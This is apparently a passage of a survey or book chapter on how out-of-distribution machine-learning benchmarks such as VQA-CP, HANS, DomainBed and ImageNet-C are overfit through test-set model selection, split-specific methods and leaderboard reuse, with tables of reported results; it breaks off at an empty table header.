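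Randomising is harder for questions with many possible answers, since every plausible answer to a prefix would have to be equally common. It also shows a model's dependence on the prefix less clearly than a reversal does. A reversed test is therefore useful for diagnosing models whose developers didn't know about it, but a poor basis for a competition.

### How researchers used the test

Almost all the methods that Teney and colleagues reviewed relied on knowing how the split was made. To explain the problem, they write A for the answer, Q for the question, V for the picture, T for the type of question according to its prefix, and S for whether an item is in training or test. A VQA model should learn

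P(A | Q, V),

the probability of each answer given the question and the picture. In VQA-CP, however, T and A determine S. A method that makes use of this is in effect learning

P(A | Q, V, T, S),

which includes information about how Agrawal and colleagues sorted the questions. One method even used the prefix labels from which they had built the dataset.

Most of the other methods were less direct. Several trained a second model on the question alone and used it to reduce the main model's reliance on the question. This is harder to call gaming, because the benchmark was meant to encourage models that depend less on the question. Teney and colleagues object that such methods are unlikely to work beyond VQA-CP, and that many would fail or need considerable reworking if the bias came from somewhere else, such as the pictures. Knowing that the prefix is unreliable is also different from knowing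 which way the answers will move. A model that ignored the prefix would not favour "no" over "yes" after training on a set full of "yes" answers, but a strong enough penalty can produce that preference.

Most groups also chose their models by test score, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Some defended this by arguing that questions held out from training would not reflect the shift. Others held out training questions and reported that these were good enough for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training.

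Choosing a model by its test score is especially risky on VQA-CP, where random guesses can beat a trained model. Teney and colleagues point out that a model may score best before training or early in it. A developer who saves a copy after each round of training and keeps the one with the best test score may therefore keep a model that has learned too little, and so exploit the reversal without knowing that it exists.

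Researchers normally checked that their methods still worked on in-domain data by retraining the model on VQA v2, so they were testing a second model trained on different data. A method that favours uncommon training answers has a large effect on VQA-CP, where the answers for each prefix are lopsided, and a much smaller one on VQA v2, where they are more balanced. The second model could therefore score well even if the method had made the first much worse on questions like those it was trained on.

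### What crude methods could score

Teney and colleagues built several deliberately crude methods to show how much these practices could inflate a score, and compared them with a standard VQA model, known as BUTD or UpDn. They also held out 8,000 questions from VQA-CP's training data to get an in-domain score for the same trained model.

| Method | In-domain, all | OOD, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
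|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 37.62% | 10.44% | 25.87% | 9.27% | 2.57% |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% |
| Standard model | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% |
| Standard model, top answer masked | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% |
| Standard model, random-image penalty | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% |
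| Learned-Mixin+H, best published method listed | not given | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% |

The last three columns break down the OOD score by question type. Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where none scored above 72.78%, and on number questions, where none scored above 31.12%. It was useless on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work.

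"Top answer masked" means that the researchers blocked the standard model's highest-ranked answer to each question, so the model gave its second-ranked answer instead. On yes/no questions, this mostly turns "yes" into "no" and vice versa. Accuracy on these questions nearly doubled, from 42.98% to 82.44%, and the overall OOD score rose slightly, but the in-domain score fell from 64.73% to 30.90%.

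The random-image penalty looks much more like a real method. During training, the researchers showed the model each question a second time with a picture from another question, and penalised it for giving the right answer a high score, since a model shouldn't be confident about an answer when it has the wrong picture. But lowering the right answer's score raises the others relative to it, so a strong penalty teaches the model to avoid answers that were common in training.

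With a strong penalty, this method scored 55.37% overall, 3.36 points above the best published method listed, but its score on in-domain questions fell by 10.5 points. The usual practice of retraining on VQA v2 would have hidden most of that loss, because the retrained model scored 57.24%, only 2.7 points below the standard model.

The penalty raised accuracy by 41 points on yes/no questions and by 29 on number questions, but by only 0.25 on the rest. The scores in the table imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. With these shares, yes/no and number questions account for about 11.5 of the 13.2 points by which Learned-Mixin+H beat the standard model. A system that used inverted guessing for yes/no and number questions and the standard model for everything else would score about 56%, more than any method in the table. It would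 be easy to build, because a simple classifier can identify the type of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy.

Some of the progress was probably real. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on the other questions from 43.95% to 45.99% and lowered it by 2.3 points on the same kind of question in-domain. Among methods trained on these questions alone, Teney and colleagues found that one called Unshuffling raised accuracy from its baseline's 43.33% to 48.06% and lost less than a point in-domain. However, members of the same team developed Unshuffling, and it worked best on VQA-CP when it used the true question prefixes.

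### Remedies and reservations

Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful but wanted researchers to use it differently. They recommended scoring the same trained model on both in-domain and out-of-distribution data, using the 8,000 held-out training questions for the in-domain score. They also recommended judging methods only on the "other" questions, where blind guessing scores almost nothing. These changes make gaming harder, but the split stays the same, so a method can still be tailored to it.

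They also asked researchers to find out where an improvement came from. Baselines should get as much tuning as the new method, and if a penalty is supposed to help, the effect should change with its strength. An earlier study by three of the same researchers had already shown why this matters. Two well-known methods trained models to focus on the parts of a picture that people considered relevant, and did well on VQA-CP. According to *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020), making a model focus on random parts worked at least as well, so the improvement can't have come from focusing on the relevant ones.

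Teney and colleagues noticed another possible problem with those two methods. The records of where people looked covered only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happened to be distributed more like those in the test set. The methods might have benefited from that too, although nobody had checked.

For future datasets, they recommended several kinds and strengths of shift, several scores instead of one, and contrast sets. A baseline that isn't given the image also remains a useful check. In their 2025 audit, Brown and colleagues found similar weaknesses in VSI-Bench by training a language model on questions and answers alone.

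The three conference reviewers of *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* accepted its main argument but wanted more evidence. One asked for a measure of statistical significance, which would help judge small differences between methods but is not needed for the 40-point gap between the standard model and inverted guessing. Two asked whether other datasets had the same problem, which experiments on VQA-CP alone could not show.

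The third reviewer objected that the random-image penalty lowered the in-domain score, which was the effect the researchers had wanted to demonstrate. The same reviewer listed the score of 55.37% among the paper's strengths, calling it a new state of the art, although the researchers had said their baselines had no real-world utility.

### Tests that look for rare answers

Kervadec and colleagues proposed a replacement, GQA-OOD. They kept the training data unchanged and selected questions with unusual answers from the evaluation data. The benchmark uses GQA, a dataset of real pictures with automatically generated questions. Most roses in the pictures are red, for example, so a question about a blue rose tests whether a model uses the picture.

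They put questions with similar contexts into groups and measured how evenly the answers in each group were spread. The measure is normalised entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d,

where pᵢ is the share of answer i and d is the number of possible answers. It is 1 if all the answers are equally common and close to 0 if one answer dominates. They kept groups that scored below 0.9. A group with 60% "yes" and 40% "no" scores 0.97 and is too balanced to include, while one with 90% "yes" scores 0.47 and goes in. Within each group, an answer counts as rare, or part of the "tail", if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. In the 90% group, "no" is in the tail and "yes" is in the "head".

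A model could still game the tail questions by always giving the unusual answer. In that group, answering "no" would get every tail question right without using the picture, but it would get every head question wrong. The rule for choosing tail questions is as public as VQA-CP's was, but Kervadec and colleagues protect against this strategy by reporting both scores for the same trained model.

They tested whether the tail score detects bias by training the standard model on two versions of GQA, one balanced and one much more lopsided. The overall scores were almost the same, at 60.7% and 59.8%, but the scores on the rarest answers were 24.6% and 18.3%.

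Methods that did well on VQA-CP did badly on GQA-OOD. One version of Learned-Mixin scored 52.0% on VQA-CP, compared with 40.1% for the standard model, but 32.2% on GQA-OOD's rare answers, where the standard model scored 42.1%. None of the bias-reduction methods raised the score on rare answers, a result that *Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey of the field, also highlights. The methods did worse on common answers too, so the result is not clear evidence that they overfit to the shift in VQA-CP. They may not suit GQA, whose questions are very different.

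VQA-CE takes another approach. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) noted that VQA-CP covers only shortcuts based on the question, while many shortcuts combine the question with something in the picture. They searched the VQA v2 training data for simple rules of this kind. For example, when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" in 98% of 667 training examples.

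Dancette and colleagues found about 1.12 million such rules, roughly 90% of which involved both words and objects. The rules overlap heavily, so this count is a poor guide to the number of distinct shortcuts. They then built a test from validation questions for which the rules give wrong answers. One such question asks about a sports field in the background of a picture with a racket, and the correct answer is "soccer". Any model trained on VQA v2 can take the test without retraining. Existing methods for reducing bias were largely ineffective on it and often lowered average accuracy as well.

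### The same questions under nine shifts

The best evidence of overfitting to VQA-CP's shift comes from Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*. Their benchmark, VQA-VS, uses questions from VQA v2, as VQA-CP does, so differences in question style can't explain the results. They split the data at random into training, validation and test sets, then selected nine OOD tests from the random test set. Each contains questions whose answers are rare given some feature: the question's prefix, a keyword, an object in the picture, or a pair or combination of these. For example, the keyword "banana" usually goes with the answer "yellow", so one test includes questions about bananas of other colours.

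The table compares several methods on the two benchmarks. All except LXMERT build on the standard model, and LMH is another name for Learned-Mixin+H. SSL trains partly on questions paired with the wrong pictures, and LPF gives less weight to common answers. LXMERT has no special protection against shortcuts, but it was trained on a large collection of pictures and text before it was trained on VQA.

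| Model | VQA-CP | VQA-VS, rare for the prefix | VQA-VS, average of nine | VQA-VS, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 41.57% | 32.43% | 46.80% | 65.20% |
| LMH | 52.01% | 33.36% | 45.85% | 56.89% |
| SSL | 57.59% | 31.41% | 45.62% | 64.81% |
| LPF, weak setting | 52.07% | 29.92% | 45.03% | 62.73% |
| LPF, strong setting | 55.67% | 28.51% | 43.31% | 54.72% |
| LXMERT | 47.19% | 36.46% | 53.70% | 72.21% |

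The debiasing methods gained 10 to 16 points on VQA-CP, but all scored below the standard model on average across the nine VQA-VS tests. Strengthening LPF raised its VQA-CP score by 3.6 points and lowered its VQA-VS average by 1.7. LXMERT scored lower than any of these methods on VQA-CP but by far the highest on VQA-VS.

The column for answers that are rare given the prefix is the most informative, because it tests the same shortcut as VQA-CP. If the methods had made models less dependent on the prefix, they should have raised scores here too. LMH gained less than a point, and the others' scores fell. The gains on VQA-CP must therefore have depended largely on its particular split, where answers that are uncommon in training become common in the test.

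The comparison isn't perfect, because Si and colleagues chose the VQA-CP models by their test scores, as is usual, but chose the VQA-VS models on in-domain validation data. When they also chose the VQA-VS models by OOD test scores, SSL went from 1.18 points behind the standard model to 0.24 ahead, which is still far from its 16-point lead on VQA-CP.

Kervadec and colleagues supplied GQA-OOD with a validation set that has the same kind of shift as the test set, so that nobody would need to use the test set itself. Si and colleagues argue that this reveals too much, since developers don't normally know in advance how conditions will change. On VQA-VS, choosing models with a shifted validation set produced nearly the same scores as choosing them with the test set. A shifted validation set protects against overfitting to the test items but does little to prevent overfitting to the kind of shift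 the two sets share.

VQA-VS also has limits. The nine features are related, so a low score on one test may be due to a shortcut that another test targets. The object tests also cover only 81 kinds of object. Si and colleagues point out that one of their own variants of LMH, built to remove biases in the visual data, helped on none of the nine tests, including those based on objects. They suggest that it learned to avoid different biases from the ones the tests' labels capture.

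### Old practices in new papers

The warnings did not quickly change how people used VQA-CP. Si and colleagues reviewed 16 methods published between 2018 and 2021. By their count, 14 relied on the known construction of the split, 14 used the test set to choose models, and 15 retrained on other data to get an in-domain score. Three of the methods appeared in 2021, a year after Teney and colleagues described these practices, and each used all of them.

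Researchers may keep choosing models on the test set partly because they need to compare their results with earlier ones. Choosing on held-out training questions will probably give a lower score, which then appears in the same table as the older scores. A researcher who switches alone is therefore at a disadvantage unless they also rerun the earlier methods. Knowing about the problem is evidently not enough, since one of the three methods from 2021 was by Si and several of the same colleagues.

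## Choosing models by their score on the test

The developers who chose their VQA-CP models by test score were using information about the test's answers, because the score depends on those answers. They could do this without looking at the test questions or knowing how the split worked. Over many rounds of selection, the scores alone can leak information about the test.

Statisticians have studied this leak mainly for random-split tests, where it seems to have done less harm than they feared. With OOD tests, developers have more reason to choose models by their test scores, and often much more to gain by doing so.

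### A thousand models fixed in advance

Suppose a developer scores one model on a test of n items. The model's true accuracy is the proportion it would get right on an unlimited supply of items made in the same way, and the test score differs from it a little by chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the probability that the difference exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). With k models, the probability that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most k times as large:

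2k exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores are within ε of the models' true accuracies. On a test of 10,000 items with δ at 5%, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The number of models has little effect because ε depends on its logarithm. These figures are worst cases. If 1,000 unrelated models all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best score would typically be about 71.5%.

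The bound holds only if the developer fixes all k models before seeing any scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that this case is of little concern, since most tests have at least 10,000 items. It adds that developers normally run their earlier models on the test before designing the next one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that models designed this way are not independent of the test data, so the usual guarantee does not apply to them.

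### Winning by majority vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how much an adaptive competitor can gain. They consider competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where the organiser withholds the right answers and competitors repeatedly submit lists of their own. If each answer is yes or no, a competitor can do the following:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
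3. For each item, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

On a test with 4,000 items, a random list of answers scores 50%, give or take about 0.8 points. Out of 1,000 such lists, about 500 will score at least 50%, and these will average about 50.6%. A majority vote among the 500 combines their small advantages, and the final list will get roughly 61% of the items right even though the competitor has learned nothing about the task. Blum and Hardt's simulation also included 8,000 items that did not count towards the published score, and the final list did no better than chance on those.

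The bound still holds for the 1,000 random lists, none of whose scores is likely to be off by more than 3.6 points. Only the last list depends on earlier scores, and its score is off by about 11 points. The bound doesn't cover this list because the competitor could have ended up with any of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ final lists, depending on which random lists reached 50%. Using 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as k in the formula gives an error of up to 30 points. In general, the attack's error grows in proportion to √(k/n), compared with √(ln k / n) for models fixed in advance.

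Few developers submit random answers, but many try a long series of small changes and combine the ones that raised the test score. Some of those changes will have raised it only by chance, and combining them adds up the chance gains, much as combining random answers does.

### Revealing less with each score

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This greatly limits the number of paths a competitor's work can take, so Blum and Hardt can apply the bound for fixed models to all the paths at once. They prove that, with k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best published score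 is at most proportional to the cube root of ln(kn)/n.

Blum and Hardt tried a version of the majority-vote attack adapted to the Ladder, and the error in the published score was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of k random lists. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed, so the rule also seems to do little harm to honest competitors.

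Later work found weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a competitor can get around the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, and that the Ladder's guarantee needs about a million test items to keep the error to one point. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker who collects the features that make the published score jump. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a modified majority-vote attack that works against the Ladder, and reports that adding random noise to the scores mostly neutralises the attack. The noise had a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of test items. On 4,000 items that is nearly five points, which is enough to hide most small improvements.

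*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a *reusable holdout*, which developers can access only through a program. The program compares a model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the scores are close, it only confirms this, which reveals a single bit of information. Otherwise, it gives the held-out score with random noise added. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out items, as long as the two scores don't disagree too often.

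That condition is a problem for OOD tests because the two scores should differ even for a model that nobody has tuned on the test. The program could rarely give a bare confirmation, so it would soon use up its allowance of noisy scores.

Both remedies also protect only against overfitting to the individual test items. If the organisers of VQA-CP had used the Ladder, they would still have published a score of about 83% on yes/no questions for the program that guesses with inverted frequencies.

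### ImageNet and Kaggle

Developers have reused random-split tests for years, mostly without such safeguards and with little sign of harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had competed on both datasets for almost a decade, and most ImageNet papers reported results on the same images used to tune the models.

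Every model did worse on the new tests, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But later models gained more on the new tests than on the old ones. This is evidence against overfitting to the old items as the cause of the drop, because later models came after more rounds of tuning and should then have gained less on the new tests. One older CIFAR-10 model scored 93.5% on the old test and 85.2% on the new one, while the best model scored 98.4% and 95.5%, so the best model's lead grew from 4.9 points to 10.3. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new tests.

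Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they asked crowd workers to pick the pictures that showed a given kind of object. Models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test when the new one used the pictures workers picked most often, but 11.8 points lower when it used pictures picked about as often as the original images. The images in both new tests came from the same website, and the researchers had removed any that were wrongly labelled.

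They could not rule out that reuse had inflated all the scores by about the same amount. Checking that would take a new test from exactly the same source as the old one, which Kaggle competitions provide. Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the test during the competition and uses another part, once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, still takes the two studies as evidence that overfitting from reuse was not the main problem.

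Tuning isn't always harmless, though. An automatic search for good settings can end with ones that generalise worse than those it found earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found signs of this in about 40% of the searches it examined.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse did so little damage. Researchers may informally follow something like the Ladder, adopting a new model only when it is clearly better than the last. The models they try may also be so similar that they amount to only a few different ones, an explanation that *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) also favours. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, theory also predicts that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

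### Why the reassurance may not carry over

Both studies compared scores on old and new items made in the same way, or as nearly as possible. This comparison can detect overfitting to the items but not to the shift, so the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle apply only to the first kind.

Developers are also more tempted to tune on the test set when it is OOD. With a random split, they can choose models on a validation set, and a model that does well there will usually do well on the test too, so tuning on the test would gain them little. With an OOD test, scores on data held out from training are poor predictors of test scores. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* argues that this magnifies the risk of tuning on the test, because the settings that suit the test are likely to be very different from those that suit the training data.

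The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes further and calls it "contradictory" to benchmark how well models generalise to an unseen kind of data, because the data are no longer unseen once a developer has scored a model on them. It accepts that researchers do this anyway because they need some way to monitor progress.

### A hundred BERTs

Models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution can differ widely on an OOD test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run began with the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Developers control both with a number called the *random seed*.

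The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and pairs of them gave the same answer on 93.1% of the items on average. On the HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On sentences that swap subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

The first HANS paper had reported 16% and 0% for these two groups of items, from a single BERT model. The averages over 100 runs were higher, at 28% and 19%. They still support the general finding that BERT relies on the shortcut, but the exact scores depended a good deal on chance.

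Such a wide spread must come from differences between the models, since the choice of test items can't explain it. HANS has 5,000 items on which lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, so a model's score should vary by less than a point from one sample of that size to another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) discusses later work on the same 100 models, which found that those that did well on these items and those that failed lie in separate "basins", or regions of parameter settings that fit the training data well. The two groups may therefore have learned different rules.

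*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports differences similar to BERT's in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Varying something as arbitrary as the random seed left in-domain scores the same but changed scores on tests of specific weaknesses.

Developers can gain a lot from this variation by choosing the model that scores best on the test. If scores are normally distributed, they can expect the best of 20 runs to be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. The table shows the expected gain for a standard deviation of 0.3 points, roughly what the BERT models showed on MultiNLI, and for one of 10 points, a little less than they showed on the HANS items.

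| Number of runs | Gain if the standard deviation is 0.3 | Gain if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 points | 12 points |
| 20 | 0.6 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 0.8 points | 25 points |

A researcher who trains a new method 20 times and publishes the best score could therefore appear to beat by 19 points an identical method that someone else trained once. The informal version of the Ladder doesn't prevent this, because 19 points looks like a clear improvement. Similarity between the models doesn't prevent it either, because they agree on most MultiNLI items but differ on the out-of-distribution test.

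Choosing the best seed in this way mainly overfits to the shift rather than to the items, because a model that scores 55% on these HANS items would score about the same on new ones from the same templates. The chosen model might be better at inference, but only a different kind of test could show that. The other parts of HANS offer a rough check. None of the 100 models scored above 14% on the items where the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer, so the model that scored 55% on lexical overlap must still have followed a closely related shortcut on at least 86% of them.

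A paper that reports the best seed usually claims that its method works, not just that one trained model does. But anyone who retrained BERT the same way should expect about 28% on the overlap items, not the best seed's 55%. McCoy, Min and Linzen recommend evaluating several runs of each model for this reason.

### DomainBed

The clearest evidence of how much the choice of settings matters comes from *domain generalisation*, where a model trains on several kinds of data, called domains, and has to work on another. In the dataset PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that some researchers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so they might have used the test domain to choose them.

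To compare methods fairly, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of programs that runs each method under the same conditions. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven datasets. One of the nine was ordinary training, which pools the data from all the training domains and minimises the average error. They chose the settings in three ways:

- by accuracy on data held out from the training domains;
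- by leaving out each training domain in turn and averaging the accuracy on the one left out;
- by accuracy on data from the test domain, which they consider an invalid way to benchmark methods.

With the first rule, ordinary training beat the best published result on each of the four datasets they compared, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They attribute this to careful tuning, a larger network and more varied alterations of the training images, so the improvement doesn't prove that earlier researchers had tuned on the test. In the more informative comparison, under equal conditions, none of the other eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule was used to choose the settings.

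ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, shows how much scores can improve with access to the test domain. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to find features that support the same prediction rule in every training domain.

| Data used to choose settings | ColoredMNIST, ordinary | ColoredMNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
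|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM scored 18.4 points higher on ColoredMNIST when its settings were chosen on the test domain instead of on held-out training data. It led ordinary training by nearly 12 points when the settings for both were chosen on the test domain, and had no lead when they were chosen on held-out training data. A paper that chose IRM's settings on the test domain and ordinary training's settings on held-out training data would report an improvement of 18 points.

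The gain cannot come from overfitting to the images used to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried only 20 combinations of settings for each method, chose between them using one fifth of the test domain's images, and calculated the final score on the other four fifths. They could tell from the scores which settings suited the changed colours, but not whether the same settings would help against a different change. IRM's small lead over ordinary training across the seven datasets comes entirely from ColoredMNIST. On the other six, it is 1.8 points behind, even with settings chosen separately for each test domain.

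ColoredMNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets with a correlation shift, meaning that the relationship between images and answers changes. The other six mainly change what the images look like, and choosing models on the test domain usually made much less difference for them. With ordinary training, it added 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, a set of photographs from different locations, but no more than 1.4 on any of the other five. The danger therefore seems greatest for the kind of test that researchers build to expose shortcuts, although one artificial dataset is weak evidence for that.

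Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule depends on an assumption about how the test data will differ from the training data, and finding a good one is a large part of the problem the method is supposed to solve. They ask researchers who use the test domain to choose settings to say so and to limit how often they use it.

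### What DomainBed left open

Publishing a selection rule doesn't prevent all leakage from the test set. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers who use DomainBed still choose which range of settings to search, and can narrow that range with the test in mind.

Yu and colleagues measured how much developers could gain by choosing settings on the test domain in two larger datasets, DomainNet and NICO++. The gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points, far less than on ColoredMNIST, but even one point matters when most methods are within a point of ordinary training. The gain shrank by 35% to 79% when the same settings had to be used for three test domains instead of one. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains. This makes it harder to fit the settings to one particular shift,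 though developers can still fit them to whatever the domains have in common.

Another leak happens before anyone chooses settings, because most of these methods start with a network already trained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs, and some of the test domains consist of similar photographs. To estimate the effect, Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the other layers as they were after ImageNet. On the Office-Home dataset, training only the last layer worked better (67.9% compared with 65.5%), so the score evidently owed more to ImageNet than to the training domains. On PACS, training only the last layer was as good as full training when the test domain was photographs (97.7% and 97.4%) but much worse when it was sketches (45.9% and 77.1%).

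When they started instead with a network pretrained on ImageNet images without the labels, full training was clearly better on Office-Home, at 57.3% compared with 43.4%. They recommend this kind of starting point, or training from scratch where the dataset is large enough. Neither is practical for testing most current models, which were pretrained on much of the web.

Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods using label-free pretraining and, on the two larger datasets, two test domains at a time. Some rankings changed a lot. With the same type of network as before, a method called RSC rose from seventh to second, while Fishr, a method developed using DomainBed, fell from third to eighth. Some of these changes may be noise, since the methods in fifth to ninth place were within 0.7 points of each other. RSC was also second with a different type of network, but only 0.2 points ahead of ordinary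 training.

SWAD came first in all three rankings, 2.0 to 3.3 points ahead of ordinary training. It averages a network's parameters over many steps of training, which tends to find solutions that still work when the parameters change slightly. DomainBed's first comparison found that no method clearly beat ordinary training, but it did not include SWAD, and that finding no longer holds. SWAD's lead is more convincing than most because it held when the pretraining, the type of network and the number of test domains changed.

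## When training data come to contain the test's changes

An OOD test depends on its data differing from the training data, so it can lose its purpose when the training data change, even if nobody alters the test or picks models by their scores on it. With ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted photographs, this can happen because researchers add similar images to the training data, or because they train on so much of the web that similar images are included anyway.

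### ImageNet-C and its rule

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. The four groups of corruptions are noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital effects (such as pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five strengths, so every image has 75 corrupted versions.

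Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the scoring compares each network with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images a network gets wrong when corruption c has strength s, and let A(s, c) be the same figure for AlexNet. The network's *corruption error* is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)].

The main score, mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

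A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. Suppose corruption raises AlexNet's error from 45% to 75% and a newer network's from 20% to 50%. The newer network's corruption error is 50/75, or 67%, although both networks' error rates rose by 30 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. In this example it would be 100%. ResNet-50 scored 105.0% on it, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that years of better networks had barely changed robustness to corruption once clean accuracy was accounted for.

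Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test's corruptions, because this would make a model look more robust than it is. Earlier studies had found, for example, that training a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it robust to other types. Anyone who trained on the corruptions anyway was supposed to say so. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, one for each group.

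The rule allowed researchers to crop and mirror their training images and to add uniform noise or other distortions that were not in the test. They could also add any other training sets they liked.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Developers often use *data augmentation*, which means altering training images at random, for example by rotating or recolouring them, so that a network trains on more varied images. By 2021 several augmentation methods had greatly improved scores on ImageNet-C, and researchers normally removed the test's own corruptions from a method before testing it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution might not be enough.

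They began with a small demonstration on CIFAR-10, training several networks with one kind of alteration each and testing them on images with motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained with geometric alterations, such as shifting the picture, did much better than a network trained on clean images, but those trained with colour alterations did no better. The training method overlaid altered copies of a picture, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid.

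To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with standard augmentation only and used the output of its last hidden layer, h(x), as a description of image x. They described a transformation t by how far it moves this output on average:

f(t) = average of [h(t(x)) − h(x)] over a sample of images x.

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

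d = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖ over 100,000 sampled augmentations a,

where f(c) is an average over 100 random instances of the corruption.

They used the smallest distance instead of the average because a network needs very few similar examples to do well on a corruption. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour), its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. The average distance would have risen steadily as the noisy images became rarer, even while the error stayed low.

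Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. The rank correlation between distance and error, which would be 1 if the closer combination always had the lower error, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the test. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Published methods mostly followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, was close to the test's noise corruptions. It was also close to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so behaves more like noise than like other blurs.

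If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. The researchers designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C to make a new test set, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They set the strengths so that a network with standard augmentation would make about as many errors as on the original test, and they fixed this procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods scored. The gains in the table are reductions in error compared with standard augmentation.

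| Training augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
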